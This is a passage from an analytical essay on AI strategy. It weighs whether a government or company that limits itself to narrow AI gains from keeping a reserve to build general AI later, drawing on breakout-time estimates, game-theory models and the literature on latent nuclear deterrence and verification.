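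These totals are probably too high for a breakout. Research budgets also pay for models that the company never releases and for ideas it will use only years later. Denain and Wu explain that a follower can also skip some experiments by reading publications, hearing rumours, training on a leading model's output or knowing that something is possible. MiniMax's figure fits this idea but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. A restraining actor could skip a lot of experiments if its rivals had carried on and others had learned their methods. If everyone had held back, it could reuse old results to reach the last frontier, but nobody would have done the experiments needed to go further.

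Post-training uses the chips less efficiently. In reinforcement learning, the model is producing attempts much of the time, and Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of only 5 to 20 per cent. If half of the operations in a run the size of Grok 4 went to reinforcement learning at 10 per cent utilisation, the run would take 34 days instead of 15 on 1.1 million chips, with 27 of the 34 days going to reinforcement learning.

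The actor largely decides how long to test the model, and an actor in a hurry will be tempted to cut testing short. Deployment can be quick because the chips that trained a model can also run it. An actor that mainly wants the model for its own research can start using it long before any public release.

Rivals might not notice the effort until it was well under way. The Institute for Science and International Security warned that Iran could start by working quietly on the weapon and delay uranium enrichment until about the fourth month of a six-month effort, leaving other countries much less than six months to react. An AI developer could likewise hide its early experiments among ordinary narrow AI work. The main training run would be harder to hide, but with a million chips it could be over within weeks.

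### What a stored model saves

*Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2015) quotes Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser's description of low-enriched uranium as "stored enrichment work". The weights of a general model (the parameters in its file) are stored training work in much the same way. An actor that has kept a model the size of Grok 4 has already done the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training, along with the associated experiments and post-training. On the figures above, that saves 67 to 158 days of cluster time with 1.1 million chips, or years with 100,000. If the actor has maintained the model, getting it running and the staff used to it might take only days or weeks.

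A reserve saves the most time when the frontier stops advancing. If all the leading developers stopped at the same time and kept their models, each would already have a system at the last frontier, and only progress beyond it would take time. An actor that had kept no model would also find that frontier easier to reach each year, as long as it kept buying chips. The original GPT-4 training run took 90 to 100 days. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) reports that by December 2025 a single Microsoft data centre could do 23 runs of that size in a month. So the longer a mutual halt lasted, the less time rivals would have to respond to a breakout.

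A stored model saves much less if a rival has kept developing general AI, and the uranium comparison is misleading here. Uranium at 20 per cent is nine-tenths of the way to weapons grade because most of the effort in enrichment comes at the beginning, whereas in AI most of it comes at the end. Epoch AI reports that the compute used to train frontier models grows fivefold each year, so a frontier model stored a year ago was trained with about a fifth of the compute used for today's best, and one stored two years ago with about a twenty-fifth. Often the owner cannot build directly on even that fraction, because developers usually train a much larger model from scratch.

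An old model can still help build its successor by writing code, running experiments and producing training data. This would shorten the experimental stage, which takes most of the time. How much it helped would depend on how good the model was at research when the actor stored it. A model from 2026 would be far more useful than one from 2023.

### When the target keeps moving

According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of national AI capability, "a determined state can always build last year's model", but that model will lag behind the systems its adversaries may field. If an actor has held back alone, the lag can grow during its breakout.

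Suppose that a model's capability depends only on its training compute, and that the compute used to train the best models keeps growing fivefold a year. An actor that takes twelve months to match today's best model will then finish with a model trained on a fifth of the compute of the best model at that time. It could plan a larger training run from the start, but that would take longer, and the compute used for the best models would grow further in the meantime.

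A single training run on a fixed cluster can match the frontier on the day the run ends only if the cluster is large enough. Suppose the cluster needs a time T₀ for a run of today's frontier size, and the frontier grows at a rate g. A run that lasts for a time t reaches t/T₀ times today's frontier, while the frontier itself grows by a factor of e^(gt). The best chance of matching it is at t = 1/g, and even then T₀ must be at most 1/(e × g), which is about 83 days if the frontier grows fivefold a year. The 1.1 million chips in the table are enough, because they need only 40 days for the estimated frontier run of 2026. But if preparation and experiments take six months first, the frontier grows 2.2-fold, the 40 days become about 87, and the same chips are no longer enough.

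This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes the actor learns nothing from the rival it is chasing. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), includes such learning in a model of two competing countries, a leader and a follower. The model measures their AI capability on a scale from 0, when AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader's speed depends on its research compute and on how capable its AI already is, since the AI helps with the research.

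The follower makes progress in two ways. It does its own research, at speed a, and it picks up knowledge from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the gap every month, written δ, so it is fast when the follower is far behind and fades as the follower gets close. If the leader halts and a stays constant, the gap G changes at the rate

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

The quantity G + a/δ therefore shrinks by the same proportion every month. If the gap is G₀ when the leader halts, then

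G + a/δ = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt)

The follower has caught up when G is zero. Solving for t gives

catch-up time = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt.

This explains how a follower six months behind can need twelve months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. "Six months behind" means that the follower would close the gap in six months at its present speed, but most of that speed comes from diffusion, which slows as the gap narrows. For a six-month gap that takes twelve months to close, u is about 3.9. If the follower starts at a speed of 1, diffusion supplies about 0.8 and its own research 0.2. Once the gap has halved, diffusion supplies only 0.4, and the total speed is 0.6. As the gap closes, the speed falls towards the 0.2 from the follower's own research. The first half of the gap takes just under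 four months to close, and the second takes just over eight.

The twelve months is an assumption rather than a finding. Gan takes both the lag and the catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then calculates how strong diffusion must be for both to be true. In the full version of the model, where research speeds up over time, diffusion has to supply 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. Gan describes the numbers as an illustrative scenario, and the result depends heavily on them. A follower that learned nothing from the leader would catch up in six months with half the leader's compute, and in 4.4 months with equal compute. In the main scenario, the follower's own research produces only as much as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that xAI had about 35 per cent as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. A well-equipped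 rival would therefore probably catch up in less than twelve months.

For a leader that gives up general AI unilaterally, the catch-up time is how long it can hold back before a rival overtakes it. A small amount of continued research could postpone being overtaken indefinitely, but a strict narrow-only policy would forbid that research. In Gan's scenario, the leader stays ahead if it spends about 0.86 per cent of its compute on research into more capable AI, compared with 50 per cent at full speed, although its lead eventually becomes very thin.

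Once the rival has overtaken it, the restraining actor becomes the follower, and the new leader has no reason to stop. If the leader advances at speed v, the gap changes at the rate

dG/dt = v − a − δG

The gap settles at (v − a)/δ, where the right-hand side is zero. The actor can overtake the leader only if its own research is faster than the leader's progress. Otherwise it ends up a fixed distance behind. With the numbers used above and a leader that moves at speed 1, that distance is six months. An actor that broke out when it was two years behind would be one year behind after about eight months and seven months behind after about 22 months. This might be enough for an actor that only wants to avoid falling hopelessly behind, but not for one that expected its reserve to restore an equal position.

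The model probably overstates how well an actor in this position would do. It assumes the follower works at full speed from the first day, but a real breakout would begin with months of preparation by a team that might be out of practice. It also applies the diffusion rule to a much wider gap than Gan considers. The leader could also slow diffusion by guarding its methods, and if this halved δ, the final gap would double to twelve months.

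A six-month lag can also matter more as AI speeds up its own development. In Gan's scenario, going from 0 to 1 at full speed takes 18 months, but the second half of the scale takes only the last three months. By Gan's formula, an actor six months behind on the same path would be at about 0.3 when the leader reached 1.

### What builders and late entrants have managed

All of these times assume that the chips are already installed and powered. If they are not, construction comes first. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses Epoch AI's records to put the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre at around four months and the fastest planned build of a gigawatt site at twelve months. The four-month build was presumably xAI's first Colossus site. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, that site took 122 days to build and another 92 days to double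 to 200,000 chips.

Few builders could repeat this. xAI started with a disused Electrolux factory, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Bisnow also reports that xAI's second site reached 200 megawatts in six months, while other large training clusters took around 15. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives Epoch AI's range for large sites as just over a year to about 3.6 years. Even an actor that already owned an empty building would need some months. Epoch AI allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation when it has no better information, which covers fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that buying tens of thousands of chips already involves lengthy negotiations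 and delivery times. In an emergency, the actor might also be competing with other buyers.

The lag between American and Chinese developers is some evidence for a gap that narrows and then stays open. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead and assumes that the trend will continue. Chinese developers have far less compute at their largest sites. Huawei's data centre in Horinger has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Two sites may not represent their countries, but the comparison is consistent with followers making up for scarce compute by learning from the leaders. Chinese developers have also never stopped building general models, so an actor returning after a long break probably could not do much better than a seven-month lag.

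xAI had to start from nothing. It was founded in 2023 with ample money but no models and no data centre of its own. Its Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, so xAI took about two years to pass its competitors in the size of its training runs. Much of that time went by before it had the chips. Colossus reached 100,000 of them in September 2024, and Grok 3 followed five months later.

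Matching the leaders in quality was harder, as Grok 4's modest results suggest. Transformer quotes a remark that "algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy." Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has since begun renting out some of xAI's computing capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google, which xAI had set out to overtake.

Meta had trained large general models for years before it fell behind. After its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025, it set up a new laboratory that summer, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and recruited heavily from competitors. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of the year the laboratory had computing power equivalent to about a million H100s, compared with 1.2 million for Anthropic. The ranges around these estimates overlap, so compute alone can hardly explain why Meta's models still trailed Anthropic's well into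 2026.

Both companies could hire people who had recently trained frontier models elsewhere, which an actor breaking out of a long mutual halt could not do. But xAI did most of its catching up before AI could take over much of the research work, so the same effort might go faster now. For an actor with plenty of chips but no stored general model, one to two years still seems a more realistic guess than the few weeks the training formula gives, and even after that long the actor might only be close to the frontier.

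## Whether the threat to build deters rivals

A reserve that takes a year or two to produce general AI may be too slow to win back a lost position. It could still be worth keeping if the prospect of its use discouraged rivals from building general AI. States without nuclear weapons have tried to deter others in a similar way. Yugoslavia, for example, had built reactors and a small reprocessing plant by 1966 but had no bomb. In 1977 one of its generals, Ivan Kukoč, warned that the country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if attacked, and added that whether it came to this "depends least of all on Yugoslavia". Fuhrmann (2024), in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, concludes that such threats can sometimes work, under fairly demanding conditions.

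### Deterrence by the ability to rebuild

The disarmament advocate Jonathan Schell based a system of deterrence on this idea in *The Abolition* (1984). He wanted the nuclear powers to dismantle their warheads but keep the means to rebuild them. An aggressor would know that its victim could rearm and strike back, so it would gain nothing by attacking. There would also be no assembled warheads to go off by accident. Schell compared the change to chess players learning to abandon a game four moves before checkmate instead of two. In the 1990s Michael Mazarr developed the proposal under the name "virtual nuclear arsenals". He thought it very promising but conceded in 1997 that the analysis was still too rudimentary to settle the case.

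Others thought latent deterrence was a bad idea. Michael Quinlan, a former official in the British defence ministry, doubted that leaders everywhere would look so far ahead. The strategist Colin Gray called the idea "appallingly poor", and the theorist Kenneth Waltz expected latency to invite instability without deterring anyone. As Fuhrmann points out, both sides had to argue from logic alone because no disarmed world has ever existed. They were also mostly asking whether latency could replace real weapons, and it might deter rivals somewhat even if it deters them less than an arsenal does.

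If every side limited itself to narrow AI, the situation would resemble Schell's world, since all of them could build general AI and none would have it. The historical evidence applies to this case only indirectly, because it comes from a world where some states had nuclear weapons and others had only the capacity to build them.

### Fuhrmann's three mechanisms

To deter a rival, a state must be able to hurt it or frustrate its plans, and the rival must think the state might do so. The rival must also believe that it will avoid the penalty if it holds back, or it has no reason to. Fuhrmann describes three ways a state without nuclear weapons can try to meet these conditions.

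In deterrence by proliferation, a state threatens to acquire nuclear weapons, and its rival's penalty is living with another nuclear power. Egypt's president Nasser made this threat in 1961, saying that Egypt would obtain atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. The threat implied a promise that Egypt would not acquire them if Israel did not.

In deterrence by delayed attack, the state threatens to respond to an attack by building a bomb and using it. Fuhrmann's example is Japan, whose neighbours know that it could make a crude weapon fairly quickly in a serious conflict. The threat can still deter despite the delay, because governments tend to consider nuclear weapons only after a war has gone badly for some time. In the Vietnam War, the United States first seriously tried to use its nuclear forces for leverage about four years after its combat troops arrived.

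Deterrence by doubt depends on rivals suspecting that a state may already have a bomb. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to make one by April 1991. The American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Iraq might use a nuclear device against his troops as they crossed the desert. Iraq did not have one, and the American-led coalition still attacked in February despite his worry.

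### Why such threats fail, and what helps

Delay causes several of the difficulties Fuhrmann identifies. A leader planning an attack has to think one step further ahead, and may see the victim as a non-nuclear state. The attacker may also expect to win before the weapon is ready. If a state is five years from a bomb, even an invasion that takes four years avoids nuclear retaliation. Leaders also give less weight to distant consequences, particularly if a successor will have to deal with them.

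A threat to build the bomb can also fail because rivals may doubt that a state would risk sanctions and the loss of allies to carry it out. The state can carry out the threat only once, since it cannot threaten to build a weapon it already has. The capability can even provoke the conflict it was meant to prevent, because a rival may attack before the weapon exists or start building its own.

Fuhrmann thinks a state can reduce these problems if it has a known plant for enrichment or reprocessing, if the stakes are high, and if its programme is visibly restrained. Already having the plant shortens the delay considerably, because countries have taken about ten years on average to start producing significant amounts of bomb material. The plant also gets rivals' attention. In the early 1980s Belgium could probably have built a bomb as quickly as Argentina, but only Argentina had an active programme,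 and it was the only one of the two that worried other governments.

A state might plausibly accept the consequences of building a bomb when the stakes are high, but nobody would expect Japan to build one because Russian aircraft briefly entered its airspace, as they did in 2006. Restraint means keeping the capability while avoiding steps that make sense only for weapons, such as preparing a test site. It makes an attack on the state's plants seem less urgent and makes the promise behind deterrence by proliferation more believable. But it weakens deterrence by doubt, because rivals who believe a state's intentions are peaceful will also believe it has no hidden bomb.

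### What happened to states that had latency

Fuhrmann tested the theory on the 33 countries that have had the sensitive technology, ten of which went on to build weapons. With the help of nuclear engineers, he identified about 250 sites where these countries did enrichment or reprocessing. He also classified each programme as restrained or racing for a bomb.

One of his tests measures how similarly pairs of rival states voted at the United Nations from 1946 to 2010. He compared pairs in which one state had acquired enrichment or reprocessing with other pairs, using matching and weighting to make the comparison as fair as possible. If the new latent state had a restrained programme, the two rivals' positions became 8 to 12 per cent more similar for at least the first six years. If it was racing for a bomb, their positions became 10 to 32 per cent less similar.

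Similar voting at the United Nations does not show that a rival would call off an attack. Fuhrmann (2024), in *Reaping Rewards*, a chapter of the same book, also examines fatal military disputes, international crises and American troop deployments. He reports that restrained latent states experienced fewer crises and that their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons, which is the result closest to what a restraining actor would want from an AI reserve. Restrained latent states allied with the United States also eventually received more American troops. States that raced for a bomb deterred conflict less reliably, and faced arms races and a significant risk of preventive attack.

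Fuhrmann acknowledges a weakness in these results. He could record what a latent state was doing, but deterrence depends on what its rivals thought it was doing, and officials within one government often disagree about that. He therefore gives more weight to his case studies than to the statistics. Ten of the cases examine whether leaders believed in latent deterrence. Many did, including Brazilian officials, who wrote in 1978 that latency increased their country's bargaining power. Such beliefs help explain why states seek latency, but their rivals may not have shared them.

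Mehta and Whitlark reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*. Their statistical study of military and bargaining outcomes finds that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". Fuhrmann objects that such studies do not identify the conditions under which latency deters. If restrained and racing programmes have opposite effects, an average over both could easily show no benefit. This might explain much of the disagreement, but it would not help a state whose rivals do not believe in its restraint. In a later article, Whitlark and Mehta add that even nuclear weapons may not deter much unless the state also has suitable forces and plans for using them.

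In *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents*, Ford (2024) concedes that countries close to having a nuclear weapon do seem to gain some ability to deter rivals, even though he had earlier argued that existing weapons must count for more than potential ones. The evidence seems to support a modest and unreliable effect, as Fuhrmann's theory predicts.

### How close is close enough

Volpe (2017) argues in *Atomic Leverage* that a state seeking concessions can be too close to the bomb as well as too far from it. Italy and Japan both used their civil nuclear programmes to put pressure on the United States during the Cold War, Japan partly to get Okinawa back. A state that is too far from a bomb cannot make a convincing threat to build one, while a state that is too close can threaten easily but has trouble proving that it will stop if it gets what it wants. Volpe concludes from the cases of South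 Korea, Japan and North Korea that the best position is around the point where a state can produce bomb material.

Fuhrmann agrees about the tension but thinks very advanced states can still reassure others by keeping to treaties and avoiding obvious weapons work. Volpe also studied bargaining with Washington rather than preventing attacks. Still, any threat to build general AI has to come with a believable promise not to build it if rivals comply, so the restraining actor would face the same tension.

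The middle position is hard to locate in AI because nothing corresponds neatly to an enrichment plant. A large cluster without a practised team is probably too little. A stored frontier model may be too much, since its owner could run it within days and could hardly prove that it never would. An actor with chips and a competent team but no stored model would need months or longer to build one, and might find it easier to bargain. But it would have to give up the stored model, which is the part of the reserve that makes the best insurance.

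### The same threats in AI

Deterrence by proliferation carries over best. The restrained actor threatens to build general AI if its rival does. A rival that is also holding back has something to lose, because it would be trading a world without general AI for an expensive and dangerous race. It also has some evidence that the actor will stay restrained if left alone, though a secret breakout would weaken that evidence.

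The threat gives much less leverage over a rival that is already building general AI, because that rival has already done what the threat was supposed to prevent. If the actor continues to hold back, the threat looks empty, but once it starts building, it has nothing further to threaten. It could instead threaten to restart at a later point, such as when the rival's systems can do most AI research. But its reserve capacity would be falling behind in the meantime, so the threat would be weakest when that point came.

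The rival may also be racing against someone else. Fuhrmann thinks North Korea probably expected its first nuclear test, in 2006, to increase South Korea's interest in the bomb. It tested anyway, because it was more worried about the United States. An AI developer competing with a third party would have a similar reason to ignore the restraining actor. The reserve might still help in negotiations with a rival that would prefer a mutual halt, because a halt would spare it another competitor. Otherwise, the reserve won't stop a racing rival, and only lets the restraining actor build general AI if the rival does.

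Deterrence by delayed attack applies less well to general AI than to nuclear weapons, because late general AI, unlike a crude bomb, may be no match for what the rival already has. The actor's threat would therefore mainly be to deny the rival a decisive lead, an advantage so large that the other side can no longer recover. To do this, it would have to restart within the response window, the time it has to detect a breakout and respond before it is too late. An actor with a stored frontier model might manage that under mutual restraint, but one that had to train a model from scratch probably could not.

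The capacity to build general AI is a poor deterrent to ordinary invasion. Fuhrmann thinks nuclear latency, the capacity to build a bomb, helps against a quick invasion only if the state is within days of having one, since the invader could otherwise overthrow the government first. General AI would also have to become militarily useful within days, and the invader could cut off power to the data centres it needs.

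Doubt might be easier to create with AI than with nuclear weapons, since outsiders can see little of what a reserve contains. A rival could hardly rule out that the actor was already running general AI in secret. This suspicion would be harmful under mutual restraint, because a rival that suspects cheating has a reason to cheat too. It matters less if the rival is racing anyway, and might even make the rival more cautious about exploiting its lead. But the actor cannot encourage the suspicion while asking everyone to believe that it uses only narrow AI.

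Rivals also need to know that the reserve works. In the early 2000s, before North Korea's first test, its officials showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a glass jar of plutonium and told his group that they had now seen the country's deterrent. The equivalent for AI is unclear. Letting a rival's experts examine the stored model would prove that it exists, but would also reveal its weaknesses. The team also could not train a general model to prove its skill, because doing so would break the restraint.

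### When restarting is worth it

A rival that knows about the reserve may still doubt that the actor would use it, since joining a dangerous race would hurt the actor as well. Gan examines this problem in a game between two countries, each of which can pause its development of general AI or advance. The example uses these payoffs:

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 2.5 each |
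| One advances and the other never answers | 3.2 for the one that advances, 0.6 for the one that waits |
| Both race | 1.0 each |

The payoffs follow from a few assumptions. Surviving is worth 1 to each country, and control over the outcome is worth another 4. A country that develops general AI alone gets all 4; otherwise the two countries split the 4 equally. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither country develops general AI, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Developing it subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both countries pause, each therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. If both develop general AI, each gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0. A country that pauses while its rival develops general AI has no share of control and gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

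Suppose one country discovers in time that the other has broken out. It can no longer have 2.5, so it has to choose between racing for 1.0 and waiting for 0.6. Gan's condition for restarting compares what the country regains with what the race adds in cost and danger:

chance of surviving a race × share of control × value of control > extra development cost + extra risk × value of survival

In the example, the left side is 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2, and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. Restarting is worthwhile, so the rival should believe the threat.

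The threat can deter a rival even if a timely answer is uncertain. A rival considering a secret breakout expects a payoff of 3.2 if nobody answers in time and 1.0 if somebody does, compared with 2.5 for keeping to the pause. Pausing is therefore its better choice if the chance of a timely answer is above about 32 per cent. This assumes that the rival calculates correctly. At 32 per cent, about two breakouts in three would still succeed, so the actor would have little protection from a rival that misjudged the odds or was willing to gamble.

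The threat fails if a race is too dangerous. With the other numbers unchanged, restarting is no longer worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe in a race exceeds about 53 per cent. In Gan's main scenario for AI development, that chance is 80 per cent at the start of the pause. A country that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join the race. The rival would know this, so even perfect monitoring could not deter it. Safety research during the pause gradually lowers the risk, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the start.

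This is a problem for a government that gives up general AI because it thinks the technology could kill everyone. The more sincerely it believes that, the less reason its rivals have to fear that it will restart. Safety research would help, but a strict limit to narrow AI might slow it. Gan's countries keep using their existing general systems while they study how to make them safer, and an actor that runs only narrow systems would have much less to study.

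An actor could try to make the threat believable by giving up some of its choice over whether to carry it out. Nuclear powers have done this in crises, for example with alerts that may let local commanders launch weapons. A government could pass a law that orders work on general AI to restart as soon as inspectors report a breakout. Rivals would take this threat more seriously, but a false report could start a race nobody wanted.

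Gan invented the payoffs for illustration, so neither the 32 per cent nor the 6.1 months is a forecast. In the game, a country that has started to advance also cannot stop when its rival finds out. A real country might back down, which would make an early and limited restart more attractive than it is in the game. The basic condition, that a threat to restart is credible only if the actor would rather race than lose, still seems sound. But some of the best reasons for restraint are reasons not to race.

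### If nobody can answer the first mover

All of this assumes that a restart can still achieve something after a rival has moved. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that it cannot. In Tan's model, whoever deploys general AI first gets nearly all the benefit if the system is safe, but both sides suffer the same catastrophe if it is not. Waiting therefore does not protect either side from a rival's mistake, and the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to go first.

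Suppose general AI is worth V to the winner, costs 1 to build and has an even chance of being safe, and an unsafe system does 10 in harm to each side. The first mover expects 0.5V − 5 − 1, and the other side expects −5. Both face the same expected loss of 5 from an unsafe system, so going first is better whenever V is more than 2. But the first mover expects a gain only if V is more than 12. Between 2 and 12, each side would rather deploy first even though it expects to lose by doing so. If V is 6, the first mover expects −3, which is still better than −5. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the harm is 100 instead of 10, the region extends from 2 to 102, so a worse catastrophe enlarges it without discouraging anyone from deploying.

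Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that waits survives as long as it can credibly threaten to retaliate. The prospect of a more destructive war then makes a first strike less attractive. Tan sees no such ability to retaliate in AI, because the winner would dominate the loser completely. If that is right, the owner of a reserve could not deter a rival by threatening to retaliate and could only use the reserve to go first.

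The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. Tan discusses an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan says the results differ because they consider the choice before a race begins, while his model starts with the race under way. Mutual narrow-only restraint is closer to their case. If the rival in the example would also hold back, waiting is worth 0 instead of −5, and deploying makes sense only when V is above 12. The risk of catastrophe then deters both sides, as one would expect. Tan's model fits unilateral restraint better, because there the rival is going ahead.

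The winner also might not take everything. If the second side kept a quarter of the value in the example, the point at which going first becomes attractive would rise from 2 to 4. Under Tan's formula, the suicide region disappears once the second side's share reaches about 45 per cent. Tan proposes securing that share through an agreement to divide the gains. A reserve might secure some of it without an agreement, if its owner could restart quickly enough to remain a serious competitor. Nobody knows what share a side six months behind could expect, and it might be close to nothing if AI was by then improving itself quickly.

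In Gan's main scenario, moving first is not always decisive. A weaker country that secretly breaks out at the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the stronger one. But even if the stronger country waits until the pause is due to end before restarting, it still reaches the most advanced level first, in month 39.6. This is because the weaker country can no longer learn from a leader once it is in front, and its own research is only about 13 per cent as fast at the same level of capability. A strong country might therefore recover even if it discovers a breakout late. It might not recover if the weaker country could use its temporary lead to disable the stronger one's data centres, and two countries of similar strength could not count on recovering this way.

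Tan's objection is therefore strongest against a reserve held against a rival that is already racing and close to a decisive lead. It is weaker when both sides are holding back, provided each thinks the other would rather keep waiting than build first.

### Threatening sabotage instead

A state could also try to stop the rival's project before it succeeds. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will deter one another's bids for dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage them. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks on training runs to physical strikes on data centres. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

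Unlike the threat to restart, this threat does not require the actor to catch up with anyone. It can work against a rival that is already racing, and it partly avoids Tan's objection because the attack comes before the rival has a finished system. A state also doesn't need general AI to bomb a power station. But it must find the project in time, and it may miss a secret run in an unknown data centre. The state must also risk a war, and a nuclear-armed rival may doubt that it would. The attacks on Iran's nuclear plants show, though, that governments sometimes carry out such threats against weaker states.

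An actor might combine its capacity to build general AI with sabotage, delaying a rival's project while it restarts its own. But the rival could also sabotage the actor's reserve capacity. If the rival mistook a training run for the start of a breakout, it could attack the data centres that were supposed to deter it.

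## How rivals judge a capability that is kept but unused

A rival that might sabotage a data centre, or restart its own work because of it, first has to judge what the data centre is for. Inspecting the building helps little, because a cluster of 100,000 chips needs the same halls, power lines and engineers whether it is screening drug candidates or training a general model. The rival can estimate the restraining actor's capacity but has to guess how the actor intends to use it. The actor may not know either, since it keeps a reserve so that it can decide later.

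### Safety for one side, danger for the other

Political scientists call this problem a security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines it as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but a navy that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Germany had reason to worry even if the British wanted only protection. The owner of a reserve kept as insurance against a rival's breakout could likewise use it to break out.

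Good intentions can change, so a rival might fully believe the present government and still worry about the next one. Jervis points out that leaders cannot bind their successors, or even their future selves, to a policy. This is a particular problem for a reserve capability, which is kept in case its owner decides to use it.

Jervis thinks the strongest driver of the dilemma is what a state loses if it cooperates and the other side does not. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be relaxed about trouble on the Continent because it would have time to respond once an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and would have been in grave danger by then, so it wanted to intervene early. American officials debating the hydrogen bomb disagreed about how great such a loss would be. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country could survive a temporary Soviet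 lead, while supporters thought one would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

Rivals of a restraining actor are likely to divide in the same way. A government that thinks it could close a six-month lead in general AI is in Britain's position and can wait for better evidence. If it thinks such a lead would be decisive, it is in Austria's position and may treat any unexplained purchase of chips as the start of a breakout. The restraining actor can do little to change this by being honest, because its rivals disagree about what general AI would do.

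Planners can also overlook the peaceful option. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum recommended building after comparing what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but it never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

Jervis gives some support to keeping a reserve. In his account, each side would gladly give up the ability to cheat if the others did too, but wants to keep it as long as they have it. He also thinks cooperation is easier when states can survive being cheated. Two rivals with similar reserves, each able to respond to the other's breakout in time, might therefore trust each other more than two rivals with none. If only one has a reserve, or if a response would come too late, the reserve makes the other side more fearful without protecting it.

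### Telling narrow work from general work

Rivals would worry less if they could see what the reserve was being used for. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* examines how far states can see this for 24 technologies with both military and civilian uses, based on two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, which depends on things like the technology's physical appearance, how it is made and deployed, and how fast an owner could convert it. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. High integration makes inspections riskier because an inspector who comes to check one thing will see many others.

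Examples from their study illustrate the four combinations:

| | Few uses | Many uses across the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: agreements, with several ways to check them | Warships: agreements between the world wars, checked by intelligence services without inspectors |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear plants: agreements with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite and cyber weapons: negotiations failed or produced nothing |

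Nuclear plants are the most useful comparison. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so states had to let inspectors in. They could accept this because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces or industry. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear know-how, but they mentioned no wider military danger. They also thought inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, giving the Soviets less reason to attack.

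Vaynman and Volpe place AI in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control, because military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart and deeply entangled.

However, Vaynman and Volpe distinguish military from civilian uses, while narrow-only restraint depends on distinguishing narrow from general ones. These distinctions don't always match, since a navy's storm forecaster is narrow despite being military, and a civilian customer-service chatbot may be general. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) applies their framework to large general models and finds them easier to convert to military use than narrow ones. A model trained to help with medical diagnosis could also sort casualties on a battlefield. Hickey adds that outsiders can more easily tell military from civilian use when conversion takes longer.

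By that standard, a finished narrow model is fairly easy to tell apart from a general one, because its owner could not convert it without training a new model almost from scratch. The chips and staff behind it are much harder to classify because they can do both kinds of work. Hickey still considers compute the most promising input to monitor, since it is even harder to tell what data and algorithms are for.

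Narrow-only restraint might also reduce the problem of integration. If ministries, banks and the armed forces all use the same general models in the same data centres, an inspector could learn something about all of them. A country with separate narrow systems could run its weather and protein models in a data centre that did no secret work and invite inspectors there. That part of its AI would resemble nuclear technology, which is hard to classify but safe enough to inspect. Vaynman and Volpe do not consider this possibility, and it would fail if military users and drug companies shared the country's largest clusters. It would also leave the spare capacity unexplained. Inspectors could visit an idle cluster without exposing trade secrets, but the country would have no innocent use to show them.

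### What inspection gives away

States often reject inspections that would seem to benefit both sides. Fear of secret cheating cannot be the whole reason that agreements are rare, because a country can always prove that it is not arming by giving its rivals enough access. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle is what else the access would reveal. An agreement has to make cheating visible without making the inspected side too vulnerable, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

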